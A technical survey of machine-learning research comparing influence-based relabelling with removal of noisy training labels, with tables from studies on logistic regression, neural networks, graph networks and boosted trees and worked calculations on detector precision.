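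Leverage matters most when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, because the average leverage is at most the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. The digit classifier in the threshold experiment had at most 784 pixel weights for 11,684 images, so its average leverage was no more than about 7%. For the Enron spam data, with 3,294 word features and 4,137 emails, the limit is 80%, although a penalty on the parameters lowers the actual average.

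Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the correction on image, text and audio data, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. The ordinary estimate usually understated the effect, while the corrected one stayed close to the result of retraining. In another test, they added a mislabelled test image to the training set of a classifier for cars and trucks. The ordinary estimate understated how much this image changed the model's prediction, and the corrected estimate was much closer. A search for harmful examples that uses the ordinary estimate could therefore miss a wrong label that the model has memorised.

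High dimension also makes influence scores depend more on the rest of the data. With few features and many examples, an example's influence approaches a value that depends only on that example and the population. Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, studied linear models in which the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. In these models, the effect of deleting one example depends on all the others, even in very large datasets. A score calculated before a round of relabelling may therefore be out of date afterwards.

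Cui also found that the most influential examples tend to lie near the decision boundary. The main analysis assumes that every label is correct and measures influence by how far the parameters move, whether or not the change is harmful. Even so, the finding suggests that when labels are mostly clean, a high score may identify an example that is hard to classify rather than mislabelled.

### Neural networks

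Logistic regression with a suitable penalty has one best set of parameters, wherever training starts, but a neural network can have many that fit the training data equally well. Two training runs on identical data may therefore produce different parameters, and the difference can be much larger than the effect of flipping one label. Damping, which makes the network's Hessian invertible, also changes the estimate.

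Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the difference between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- **Starting point:** influence describes a change near the current parameters, whereas retraining usually starts again from the original initialisation.
- **Damping:** the added term acts as a penalty for moving away from the current parameters.
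- **Unfinished training:** if the network hasn't reached an optimum, retraining also includes the effect of further training, which has nothing to do with the deleted example.
- **Linearisation:** the formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- **Solver error:** the program solves the linear system only approximately.

The first three caused most of the difference on every task Bae and colleagues tried. They concluded that the estimate fairly accurately approximates a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To calculate the PBRF for a deletion, one starts from the current network and raises the loss on the deleted example, while penalising changes to the parameters and to the predictions on the training data.

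The table gives the Pearson correlations between the influence estimates and three other calculations of the change in test loss after deleting a random handwritten digit.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from current parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
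| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each experiment used only 20 deletions, so the individual correlations for retraining are uncertain, but they clearly differ from the last column. By comparison, all five sources of error were small for logistic regression on two small datasets.

These results were a reply to Basu, Pope and Feizi, who had called influence estimates in deep learning "fragile" in 2020. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many uses, including finding mislabelled examples. That may well be true of detection, but a high correlation with the PBRF doesn't establish that test loss will fall after retraining, as Kong and colleagues promise. The PBRF also holds the network close to its current predictions, many of which are wrong if the network has memorised thousands of wrong labels. As Bae and colleagues removed more examples, the linearisation error rose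 sharply, so their good results for single deletions don't extend to relabelling a large part of the dataset.

Kumar and Hemachandra also retrained from scratch but found a correlation of 0.83 for single nodes, which seems inconsistent with these figures. Across runs, their correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.86, even when training had not fully converged. Their graph networks were much smaller, with one hidden layer of 10 or 16 units, and deleting a node also removed its links, which may make the effect larger and easier to detect. Influence can therefore predict the effect of retraining for some neural networks, but success on one architecture is weak evidence that it will work on another.

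Later methods fix parts of the problem. Wang and colleagues' faster solver reduces the last source of error, which Bae and colleagues had found to be small, and makes weaker damping practical. Tan and colleagues' estimate tracks the model through training, and in their test on a language model it came much closer to retraining than the older estimate did. Both results concern removing training examples. For flipped labels, a more accurate inverse Hessian does not correct the straight-line error when the network fits the original label confidently.

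### How to limit the damage

A threshold is the protection that needs the least computation, because it uses only one set of influence scores. It screens out examples whose positive influence may be estimation error, but it doesn't address the assumption that the effects of separate flips add up. In the 100-label example, all 70 harmful labels have the same influence, so any threshold flips either all of them or none. On real data the scores differ, but a threshold that works at one noise level can be wrong at another, as the digit experiment showed.

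Flipping labels in small batches, with retraining and new scores after each batch, reduces the error from adding up the estimated effects of many flips. With batches of five, the 100-label example needs two rounds. The reference gradient falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and then to zero, where no label is harmful and the procedure stops. With batches of eight, the second round overshoots to 16 flips, and the labels of 0 become harmful. A sensible rule is to undo any batch that raises the reference loss and try a smaller one.

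Recalculating influence after each batch requires retraining the model first. For logistic regression, a round often takes seconds. For the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network that Kong and colleagues used, finding the harmful examples took seven to nine hours, so ten rounds would take about three or four days on the same hardware. Recalculation also can't correct a bias that affects every round, such as the gap between the PBRF and retraining from scratch.

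The third option is to rank the labels once, flip different numbers of them, retrain each time and keep the version with the lowest reference loss. Trying 0, 10, 20, 40 and 70 flips in the 100-label example would find the ideal. Kong and colleagues did something similar when they used clean data to choose among eleven thresholds between 0 and 0.01. This catches errors from any source, because it measures the loss of the retrained model. The comparison should also include deletion, since the theorem doesn't show which is better for a whole group. However, this method can only choose among the sets that the ranking produces, and the chosen version's reference loss will be somewhat optimistic because it was used to make the choice.

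Logistic regression is usually fast enough to train that one can both flip labels in small batches and retrain at the end to check the result. With a large network, the available computing time is better used on a few retraining runs with different random seeds than on a more precise influence score for each label.

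## What happened when labels chosen by influence were flipped?

Flipping labels chosen by influence usually gave a better model than leaving the labels alone. When researchers also tried deletion, flipping usually did slightly better, but it made one neural network clearly worse. Both main studies gave the method clean examples that they didn't use for the untreated model, and neither checked whether training on those examples would have worked as well.

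### Ten binary datasets

In the first full test, Kong and colleagues trained logistic regression on ten binary datasets, ranging from medical records to advertising clicks, without adding any wrong labels. They set aside a random 30% of the training data as the reference set, used it to calculate influence and choose the threshold, and measured cross-entropy on separate test data.

The table shows the average test loss over five repetitions for eight of the datasets. Removal deletes every harmful example. Subsampling is UIDS, the best earlier method, which samples the training examples according to their influence.

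| Dataset | Untreated | Removal | Subsampling | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.0914 | 0.0731 | 0.0786 | 0.0649 |
| Diabetes | 0.5170 | 0.5083 | 0.5068 | 0.4920 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.0245 | 0.0221 | 0.0238 | 0.0207 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.5952 | 0.5946 | 0.5845 | 0.5806 |
| Covtype (forest cover) | 0.6936 | 0.6843 | 0.6784 | 0.6776 |
| Criteo clicks | 0.4911 | 0.4995 | 0.4895 | 0.4894 |
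| Avazu clicks | 0.3449 | 0.3576 | 0.3447 | 0.3447 |
| Adult (census income) | 0.3383 | 0.3383 | 0.3383 | 0.3383 |

Relabelling beat or tied with both alternatives on all ten datasets, but its advantage varied. On breast cancer, removal cut the loss by 20% and relabelling by 29%. On Adult, none of the three methods changed the first four decimal places of the loss, and flipping labels at random gave a slightly lower loss, 0.3381. On Criteo and Covtype, the gap between relabelling and subsampling was smaller than the standard deviation across repetitions. The untreated Covtype model was also a weak baseline, slightly worse than a model that outputs 0.5 for every input, which has a loss of 0.6931.

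Even the breast-cancer result is less certain than it looks, because the whole dataset has only 683 examples. Kong and colleagues give no standard deviation for the untreated model, which suggests that all five repetitions used the same split. On a test set of 200 examples, if the model gave one true label a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the average loss would rise by 0.011, which is more than the difference of 0.008 between removal and relabelling.

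The comparison with removal was also uneven, because relabelling had a tuned threshold while removal deleted every training example with positive influence. On Criteo and Avazu, deleting them all made the model worse than leaving the data unchanged. Tuning a threshold for removal too would probably have prevented this, since a high enough threshold removes nothing.

The digits may provide a cleaner test. The loss of 0.0207 matches the run in the threshold experiment that flipped 71 of 11,684 labels. If the program followed the algorithm in the appendix, it also deleted the other harmful examples, so it differed from removal only in flipping those 71 instead of deleting them. In that case, flipping lowered the loss from 0.0221 to 0.0207, as the theorem predicts. If the program kept the other harmful examples, as the main text describes, the two runs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect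 of flipping.

### Adding up to 80% noise

Kong and colleagues then flipped between 0% and 80% of the training labels at random in four datasets, using logistic regression on three of them. As the noise increased, the loss rose for the untreated model, removal and subsampling, but hardly changed for relabelling. They were surprised that relabelling at 80% noise gave a lower loss than an untreated model trained on the original labels. In the digit threshold experiment, however, even the best threshold gave a higher loss at 80% noise than the untreated model had without noise.

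With two classes, 80% noise makes most labels wrong, so a model trained on them learns to predict the opposite class. These labels look exactly like labels with 20% noise and the two classes swapped, so only the clean set can show which way to correct them.

A few clean examples are enough to show whether most training labels are wrong. If a digit classifier trained at 80% noise gets nearly all of ten clean images wrong, flipping every training label would cut the noise to 20%. At 20% noise, the digit classifier trained without relabelling had a loss of 0.2567, so influence-based relabelling achieved much more than flipping every label would.

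However, test loss exaggerates how much damage the noise did to the classifier's decisions. Suppose a classifier is perfect except that it learns the noisy probabilities. It assigns the true class a probability of 0.8 at 20% noise, 0.5 at 50% and 0.2 at 80%, so its test losses are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61. The untreated digit classifier's losses were very close to these, at 0.26, 0.69 and 1.60. At 20% noise, it may therefore have made few errors and merely been underconfident.

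Someone who estimated the flip rate r on the reference set could correct most of this with the formula for symmetric noise, (q̃ − r)/(1 − 2r), without changing any labels. The formula works even at 80% noise, where it turns 0.2 back into 1. Kong and colleagues did not include this correction as a baseline. They also reported only losses for logistic regression, so the effect of relabelling on the error rate is unknown.

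At 50% noise, no such correction is possible because the labels are coin flips. The trained model outputs about one half for every input. With labels coded as −1 and +1, the earlier formula for influence in logistic regression then simplifies, after averaging over the reference set, to

influence ≈ −¼ y m·H⁻¹x

where m is the average of the reference inputs, each multiplied by its clean label. An example is harmful exactly when y and m·H⁻¹x have opposite signs. Flipping every harmful label therefore gives each example the sign of m·H⁻¹x, whatever its observed label was.

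When every output is one half, the Hessian doesn't depend on the labels, so H⁻¹m is the weight vector of a linear classifier that uses only the clean labels and the inputs. In effect, the method fits a classifier to the reference set, uses it to label the training inputs, and trains on the result. The low losses at 50% noise show that this works well on easy data, but the noisy labels contributed nothing to those losses.

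These flips were also random. A randomly flipped label is easier to find than most real mistakes because it usually differs from the labels of many similar examples.

### Neural networks

Kong and colleagues also tested two neural networks on ten-class image data without added noise. The smaller, LeNet, had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and the larger had six convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. Because there were ten classes, they replaced each harmful image's label with a list of class weights instead of flipping it. The table shows average test losses.

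| Data and network | Untreated | Removal | Subsampling | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small | 0.0283 | 0.0256 | 0.0261 | 0.0251 |
| Digits, larger | 0.0322 | 0.0289 | 0.0302 | 0.0281 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 1.1641 | 1.1721 | 1.1534 | 1.2631 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 0.7744 | 0.7859 | 0.7910 | 0.6052 |

On CIFAR-10, relabelling cut the larger network's loss by 22%, while removal and subsampling slightly raised it. Some of this gain may come from better calibration. Suppose the network gives an image's observed class a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other nine. By the formula for the weights, the new label puts about 0.075 on each of those nine classes and nothing on the observed one. Training on such labels makes the network less confident without favouring any one of the other classes. If the network was overconfident, its loss could fall substantially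 with little change in accuracy. Kong and colleagues don't report accuracy for these runs.

With the small network, relabelling raised the loss from 1.1641 to 1.2631. Kong and colleagues say it behaved like random relabelling because this network classifies CIFAR-10 poorly even with clean labels, which makes the harmful images hard to identify. But random relabelling did much worse, with a loss of 1.6247. A better explanation may be that flipping magnifies mistakes in the influence scores. Relabelling raised the loss by 0.099, compared with only 0.008 for removal. This fits the gradient identity, which implies that flipping a helpful example does more harm than deleting it.

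Tuning should have prevented this failure, because the method flips nothing if the threshold is high enough. Perhaps the range of thresholds, which ended at 0.01, was too narrow. The reference set may also have been too small to show that the flips were harmful. The appendix gives the set's size as 100 images in one place and 1,000 in another.

After relabelling, Kong and colleagues continued training the networks from their current parameters at a lower learning rate. Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates poorly predict the effects of retraining from scratch, so the estimates are better suited to continued training. Because Kong and colleagues didn't retrain from scratch, their results don't show how a new network trained on the altered labels would perform.

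With added noise, the larger network's loss on CIFAR-10 rose under relabelling, as it did under the other methods. Kong and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate influence estimates. For deep networks with noisy labels, they propose a variant that selects examples by training loss instead of influence.

### Graphs with 50 clean nodes

Kumar and Hemachandra used far less clean data. Their method, DeGLIF, trains a graph network on noisy labels and calculates influence on 50 clean nodes. It then changes the labels of the nodes it flags and trains a second network on the updated labels. They tested it on two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer, and on Amazon Photo, a network of products. They changed between 5% and 50% of the training labels in steps of 5% and averaged the test accuracy over five runs.

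The table compares an ordinary graph network with the version of DeGLIF that flags nodes by their total influence.

| Dataset and noise | Method | 10% noise | 30% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, symmetric | Untreated | 84.5% | 76.5% | 59.1% |
| | DeGLIF | 84.7% | 84.3% | 80.5% |
| Citeseer, symmetric | Untreated | 73.9% | 63.4% | 48.0% |
| | DeGLIF | 81.2% | 78.8% | 74.3% |
| Amazon Photo, symmetric | Untreated | 87.1% | 84.6% | 75.2% |
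| | DeGLIF | 91.6% | 89.8% | 82.6% |
| Cora, pairwise | Untreated | 85.2% | 72.7% | 43.7% |
| | DeGLIF | 85.9% | 78.5% | 51.8% |

These datasets have between six and eight classes, which makes symmetric noise much easier to correct than in binary data. At 50% noise on Cora, half of the nodes in each class keep their true label, and each of the other six labels is given to only about 8%. Pairwise noise is closer to the binary case because every flipped label moves to the next class in a fixed order. At 50%, the true label and the next one are equally common, and DeGLIF reaches only 51.8%.

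Kumar and Hemachandra also merged the classes to make binary versions of all three datasets. They report a similar trend, but show the comparison only as a heat map. Each row is scaled so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so the size of the differences is unknown. In a separate experiment on binary Cora, DeGLIF's accuracy with 50 clean nodes was 91.3% at 10% noise, 78.5% at 35% and 57.8% at 50%. The larger class contains about 64% of the nodes, so always predicting that class would probably have been more accurate at 50% noise.

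With more than two classes, DeGLIF can also replace a wrong label with another wrong one. This happened more often as symmetric noise increased, and the increase was steeper with pairwise noise. In a four-class version of Cora with 10% pairwise noise, DeGLIF restored the true class for 86% of the wrong labels it had correctly flagged. At 50% noise it did so for only 27%, less than the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three remaining classes.

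In binary classification, flipping a wrong label always corrects it, so the concern is how many correct labels the method also flips. Applying DeGLIF repeatedly to Cora reduced the share of wrong labels, so it corrected more labels than it made wrong. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, and it stopped before all the labels were correct.

DeGLIF's lead over competing methods depends partly on how the data is split. Its closest overall rival was TSS, which uses nodes' positions in the graph to find those likely to have correct labels and trains on them first. On the split that TSS's developers used, the two methods performed about equally well. At 50% noise on Cora, DeGLIF reached 79.6% and TSS 80.2% with symmetric noise, while DeGLIF reached 53.0% and TSS 47.0% with pairwise noise.

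Kumar and Hemachandra then trained TSS on the labels DeGLIF had corrected. Its accuracy rose to 81.5% with symmetric noise and 54.7% with pairwise noise. This is good evidence that the new labels were useful, because the second learning method was the same in both cases. But at 20% symmetric noise, the corrected labels didn't help TSS, whose accuracy went from 85.2% to 84.9%.

The gains were smaller on a citation network of 169,000 papers, where DeGLIF used 400 clean nodes. At 50% noise, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 65.1% with symmetric noise and from 31.6% to 36.7% with pairwise noise. At 5% noise there was no clear difference.

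The method may also have used more clean labels than it appears. On Cora and Citeseer, the 50 clean nodes came from a validation set of 500, which Kumar and Hemachandra also used to tune the threshold. If the other 450 labels were clean too, the method benefited from ten times as many clean labels as the influence calculation used. The experiments also do not include a version that deletes the flagged nodes, so they test the relabelling procedure as a whole but not the theorem that relabelling beats removal.

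### Changing a single prediction

*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* compares flipping labels with deleting examples, but it measures the effect on one prediction at a time instead of on test risk. The estimated number of flips needed was about a fifth to an eighth of the number of deletions. When the search found a sufficient set of labels, retraining confirmed the predicted change in 75% of cases for tweets but only 52% for student essays. Using features from BERT, a pretrained language model, made little difference to the essay result.

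Reversing a prediction took fewer label flips as the added random noise rose from zero to 50%, although accuracy hardly changed up to 30%. Symmetric noise should have this effect because it moves probabilities towards one half before it changes many decisions.

The paper also tested systematic mislabelling. The experimenters gave 40% of loan applicants an arbitrary "tag X" and changed the labels of 90% of the creditworthy applicants with that tag to "default". They then looked for training labels that, if flipped, would reverse the model's mistakes. On average, 60% of the labels selected for misclassified applicants with tag X came from the group they had mislabelled, compared with 23% for other misclassified applicants. Influence can therefore help to trace a biased decision to biased labels. But the experimenters didn't measure how the flips affect predictions for everyone else, so the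 results don't show whether test risk would fall.

### Choosing the label with the best influence

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, scored every possible label of a training image and chose the one with the best score. With standard influence and two classes, this is the same as flipping every harmful label. By the gradient identity, the influences of an example's two labels have opposite signs, so the helpful label always has the better score.

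They counted how often the chosen label was the true one in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, two image datasets with real human labelling errors. The middle column uses whichever version of the network saved during training gave the best results.

| Labels | Standard influence | Best saved network | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, several annotators combined | 5.3% | 31.3% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, one annotator | 9.0% | 75.9% | 92.5% |
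| CIFAR-10N, worst labels | 19.3% | 71.5% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100N | 0.3% | 2.6% | 70.6% |

Standard influence was right less often on the combined labels than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. On the worst labels, about 60% of which are correct, it did worse than leaving them unchanged. This is probably because a fully trained network gives most observed labels a probability close to 1, which makes their gradients, and so their influence, almost zero. The other nine labels have large gradients, and unless all nine appear harmful, one of them gets a better score. The method therefore rejects nearly all observed labels, including correct ones. This would also explain why its accuracy is lowest on the cleanest labels. It can't happen with two classes, because the only alternative to a helpful label is a harmful one.

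Ye and colleagues blame the shape of the reference loss. If it curves sharply around the current parameters, a linear estimate can be wrong even when the predicted parameter change is right. They therefore tune the network on the clean reference set until it reaches a flat minimum, where small parameter changes barely affect the loss. They then score each label by

g·H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient with that label and H is now the Hessian on the reference set. A low score means that the label fits what the network learned from clean data.

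For binary labels, the gradient identity makes the flipped label's score (p/(1 − p))² times the observed label's score, so the label with the higher probability always has the lower score. The method therefore replaces each observed label with the prediction of a network tuned on clean data, and the Hessian has no effect on the choice. The high accuracies support using clean data to correct labels, but they are little evidence that influence is a good way to choose binary flips. They also measure label recovery, which need not match the change in test loss after retraining.

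### Letting influential examples vote

In *INFFEED*, Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on one part of the training data. For each text in the other part, they found the training examples with the most helpful influence on it and replaced its label with the result of a vote among those examples' labels. They then continued training on the relabelled texts and measured performance on test texts with their original human labels.

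One of their six datasets, a collection of sarcastic and non-sarcastic posts, is binary. They measured macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and weights the classes equally. With a weighted vote, macro-F1 rose from 0.603 to 0.629 for BERT and from 0.612 to 0.635 for DistilBERT, a smaller model. Both gains are statistically significant at the 5% level. They show that influence can improve decisions as well as probabilities. Unlike the theorem's rule, however, this one changes a label because influential examples disagree with it, whether or not the label raises the loss on a reference set.

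Banerjee and colleagues also tested Kong and colleagues' method on all six datasets, using pretrained text features. It scored higher than subsampling on four and lower on two. On the binary sarcasm data, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.546 and 0.541. Ordinary BERT training beat both methods on every dataset, but the models differed too much for a fair test of relabelling. These mixed results suggest that the consistent advantage over subsampling in test loss may not extend to classification decisions.

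In another experiment, people rechecked only the machine-generated labels that had a harmful influence, about one in a thousand. The resulting model performed almost as well as one trained entirely on human labels. Here, too, people decided whether each suspicious label was wrong.

### Training on the clean examples

Anyone with a clean reference set could train on it, alone or together with the noisy data. Neither Kong and colleagues nor Kumar and Hemachandra report how relabelling compares with this approach. The comparison matters most for Kong and colleagues, whose reference set was nearly half the size of the remaining training set.

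The reference set held 30% of the original training examples, and the other 70% stayed in training. Symmetric noise at rate r multiplies the number of examples needed by about 1/(1 − 2r)², so n noisy labels in the reference set may carry roughly as much information as n(1 − 2r)² clean ones.

| Noise in the 70 training labels | Equivalent clean labels | Clean labels in the reference set |
|---|---|---|
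| 0% | 70 | 30 |
| 10% | 45 | 30 |
| 20% | 25 | 30 |
| 40% | 3 | 30 |
| 50% | 0 | 30 |
| 80% | 25 | 30 |

The figure for 80% noise assumes we already know from the clean examples that most labels are wrong. By this estimate, the reference set contained more information about the classes than all the noisy labels combined at every tested noise level from 20% to 80%. A model trained only on the reference set might also have had a nearly flat loss curve, since noise in the other labels wouldn't affect it. The reference set could also help explain why relabelling at 80% noise sometimes beat an untreated model with clean labels, because the untreated model was trained without it.

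DeGLIF is a harder test in this respect because Cora has about 1,200 training nodes and only 50 clean ones. By the same calculation, the noisy labels in the binary version are more informative than the clean nodes until the noise reaches about 40%. Good results below that level are therefore less likely to come from the clean labels alone, although the calculation ignores the links between nodes.

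Relabelling can also be combined with training on the clean reference examples, but these should join the training set only for the final round, after they have been used to choose the threshold and the labels to flip. Once a model has trained on them, their loss is no longer a fair estimate of test risk, and influence calculated from that loss becomes unreliable.

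## Does relabelling beat removal when suspect labels are found in other ways?

Relabelling has no general advantage over removal when a detector finds suspect labels without using influence. Most detectors flag labels that contradict a model's predictions or the labels of similar examples. These labels aren't necessarily harmful, so the theorem by Kong and colleagues doesn't apply to them. Which option works better depends mainly on how many of the flagged labels are wrong and how noisy the rest of the data is. Few studies compare the two directly, and most of the differences they found are small.

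### How many flags must be right

A detector's precision is the share of its flagged labels that are wrong. Flipping a binary label corrects it if it was wrong and makes it wrong if it was correct, so flipping every flagged label reduces the number of wrong labels only if precision is above one half.

It is harder for relabelling to beat removal than to beat leaving the labels unchanged. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 1,000 labels with 60% precision. It finds 600 wrong labels, misses the other 400 and flags 400 correct ones. The last column of the table accounts for both the size of the dataset and its noise, using the earlier rule that n labels with a share r wrong are worth roughly n(1 − 2r)² clean ones.

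| Treatment of the flagged labels | Examples left | Wrong labels | Share wrong | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 6,400 |
| Flip | 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 7,100 |
| Remove | 9,000 | 400 | 4.4% | 7,500 |
| Correct perfectly by hand | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 8,500 |

Flipping leaves cleaner data than removal only if the flipped labels are more accurate than the unflagged ones. Here 60% of the flipped labels are correct, compared with 95.6% of the unflagged ones. If a detector flags exactly as many labels as are wrong, and fewer than half of all labels are wrong, flipping can at best tie with removal. The detector then flags one correct label for every wrong one it misses. Flipping makes those correct labels wrong, so any errors make up a larger share of the flagged set than of the larger unflagged set.

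Flipping is more likely to beat removal when the data is very noisy and the detector is selective. If 4,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong and the detector flags 2,000 with a precision of 80%, only 70% of the unflagged labels are right. Removal therefore leaves 30% of the remaining labels wrong, while flipping leaves 28% of all the labels wrong.

Flipping can be better than removal even when it leaves more errors, because it keeps more examples. In the first example, the two options break even at a precision of about 73%. Both are then worth the same number of clean labels, although flipping leaves 5.4% of the labels wrong and removal leaves 3.0%. This calculation treats the remaining errors as random. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster among rare and borderline cases, where a wrong flip does more damage, so the break-even precision is probably higher.

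The rule about one half applies only to automatic flips. A second annotator (a person or a language model) can look at the input and confirm the observed label. If this annotator labels 90% of the 1,000 flagged examples correctly, 5% of all labels in the dataset are wrong afterwards. That is slightly more than after removal, but the dataset is as useful as about 8,100 clean labels instead of 7,500. Because only 40% of the flagged labels were originally right, any accuracy above 40% would reduce the number of errors.

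### Which inputs removal loses

Removal discards a larger share of some parts of the data than of others. In a benchmark of label-error detectors on 19 text and tabular datasets, 15 of them binary, George and colleagues found that detectors usually removed too many examples of the rarer class. A model trained on few such examples predicts them badly, so their labels are more likely to be flagged as wrong. Filtering each class separately, which kept the class balance about the same, made no consistent difference to the final model.

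Flipping doesn't protect a rare class, even though it keeps every input. Suppose a dataset contains 500 true 1s, and a detector wrongly flags 200 of them because they are unusual. Either method leaves 300 correctly labelled 1s. If the flagged examples are removed, the model has no examples of the unusual kind and has to extrapolate from the others. Flipping is worse because the model then trains on 200 examples of that kind with the wrong label.

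### How other detectors work

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes most detectors by three choices. The first is whether the model used to check a label was also trained on it. The second is how to measure disagreement between the model and the label, for example by the loss, or by the margin between the model's score for the observed class and its highest score for any other class. The third is how to combine these measurements over training. No detector was best in every setting, but averaging the model's probabilities over all epochs and then taking the margin ranked near the top in all of them.

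Confident learning, one of the best-known detectors, also accounts for a model being more confident about one class than another. It first gets class probabilities for each example from a model that wasn't trained on that example. It then sets a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the model gives that class across the examples labelled with it. If the threshold for class 1 is 0.8, an example labelled 0 counts as a likely error when the model gives class 1 a probability above 0.8. When both classes pass their thresholds, the method uses the one with the higher probability. It uses the resulting counts to estimate how many labels of each class are wrong, then flags that many.

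Pickler and colleagues assume that a specialist correctly relabels every flagged example, so their benchmark measures only the quality of detection. A false alarm takes the specialist's time but adds no error. Each detector flags as many labels as are wrong, and its score is the share of errors it misses. A detector that misses 40% of the errors therefore has a precision of 60%, as in the worked example. The specialist would leave 4% of the labels wrong, while automatic flipping would leave 8%, so a good score in this benchmark is not enough to justify automatic flips.

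RDIA-LS, the variant Kong and colleagues propose for deep networks, also flags examples without using influence, relying on their training loss instead. A high loss means a low p, so by the gradient identity, flipping such an example should have almost the same effect as deleting it. This estimate covers only single examples, and removing a large group can still do more harm than flipping it because the dataset shrinks.

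### Boosted trees on tabular data

Eisenbürger, Otten and colleagues (2024), in *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise*, paired four detectors with both removal and relabelling. Gradient boosting builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. After 15 rounds of training, the program began to remove flagged examples or relabel them with the class to which the model had recently assigned the highest probability. The table shows test accuracy when 30% of the labels are wrong, with ranges across the four detectors.

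| Dataset | Classes | Untreated | Relabelling | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census income) | 2 | 85.9% | 86.0–86.1% | 85.5–86.0% |
| Breast cancer | 2 | 90.4% | 90.4–91.3% | 91.3–93.0% |
| Covertype (forest cover) | 7 | 76.9% | 73.7–74.6% | 72.6–74.4% |

Relabelling did slightly better than removal on the census data, and removal did better on the breast-cancer data, but each figure comes from a single run. The breast-cancer accuracies are consistent with a test set of 114 cases, in which the largest gain, 2.6 percentage points, would mean three more patients classified correctly.

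There is also some doubt about how much noise the census labels contained. Two of the detectors flag a label when the model favours the other class. With two classes, such a detector is right about a label exactly when the model's prediction is right. Eisenbürger and colleagues report that each was right on 98.5% of the census labels, which is hard to reconcile with a model that classifies 86% of new cases correctly.

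On Covertype, both treatments lowered test cross-entropy but also lowered accuracy. About 60% of the flagged labels were wrong when treatment began, so the program also removed or changed many correct ones. One likely reason cross-entropy fell is that noisy labels make a model underconfident. Removing or changing the labels that contradict its predictions restores some of that confidence, even if accuracy falls.

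### Graphs with many wrong labels

The clearest case for relabelling comes from *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution* (Kumar and Hemachandra, 2026), which tests a graph method called LENS with and without relabelling. LENS relies on linked nodes often belonging to the same class. It treats a node's label as suspect if leaving that node out makes the labels around its neighbours more uniform. LENS measures uniformity by entropy and either adds up the changes over all the neighbours or takes a vote among them.

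The simpler version trains a graph network only on the nodes that pass this check. The other version then uses that network to relabel the remaining nodes and trains again on all the nodes. A relabelled node gets the most probable class, or the second most probable if the most probable class is its observed label. With two classes, this rule would flip every flagged label, even when the network predicts that label.

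The table shows average test accuracy over five runs on Cora, the citation network with seven classes, for the version that adds up the changes.

| Noise | Removal | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 10% | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| Symmetric, 30% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 81.6% | 82.6% |
| Pairwise, 10% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Pairwise, 30% | 79.2% | 81.2% |
| Pairwise, 40% | 70.8% | 74.6% |

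At 10% noise, relabelling was slightly worse than removal. At 40% noise or more, it was better for both versions of the detector and both types of noise. Most of the gains are about as large as the variation between runs, so their consistent direction is better evidence than any single figure.

The number of flags helps explain this pattern. At 40% symmetric noise, the version in the table flagged 1,553 of the 2,708 nodes, and 61% of those had wrong labels. Removing every flagged node would discard more than half the data. The voting version flagged 1,080 nodes, of which 80% had wrong labels. Kumar and Hemachandra found that most false alarms occurred where classes meet, so they added a check that spares nodes with very mixed neighbourhoods.

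### Relabelling with the correct answer

George and colleagues tested both treatments in their benchmark, but the comparison was unequal. Removal was automatic, while for relabelling they assumed extra supervision and corrected the 10% of examples whose labels each detector scored as least reliable. They used two kinds of noise. In one, each example had a 30% chance of getting a random label, which makes about 15% of binary labels wrong. In the other, the labels came from imperfect rules, such as keyword matches.

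Correcting the least trusted labels usually lowered test cross-entropy more than correcting the same number at random, so the detectors did find labels worth correcting. Removal also beat training on all the data in most cases when a clean validation set was used to choose how many examples to remove. With a noisy validation set, removal brought no improvement, and tuning usually led to removing nothing. When the validation labels come from the same faulty rules as the training labels, a model that has learned the rules' mistakes looks accurate.

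Rule-based noise was usually harder to handle than random noise. A detector's success with random noise on a dataset didn't predict its success with rule-based noise on the same inputs. This limits what we can conclude from the experiments on trees and graphs, since both used artificial flips that didn't depend on the input.

### Removal alone can recover a lot

Removal is a strong alternative to relabelling when labels are very noisy. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, removing the flagged examples and retraining raised the accuracy of image classifiers in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 percentage points on average. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points, so the gain came from the choice of examples.

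On 11 of those settings, the paper compared three ways of choosing what to remove.

| Method | Removed labels that were wrong | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's audit | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Confident learning | 84.6% | 90.3% |
| Highest training loss | 75.3% | 85.8% |

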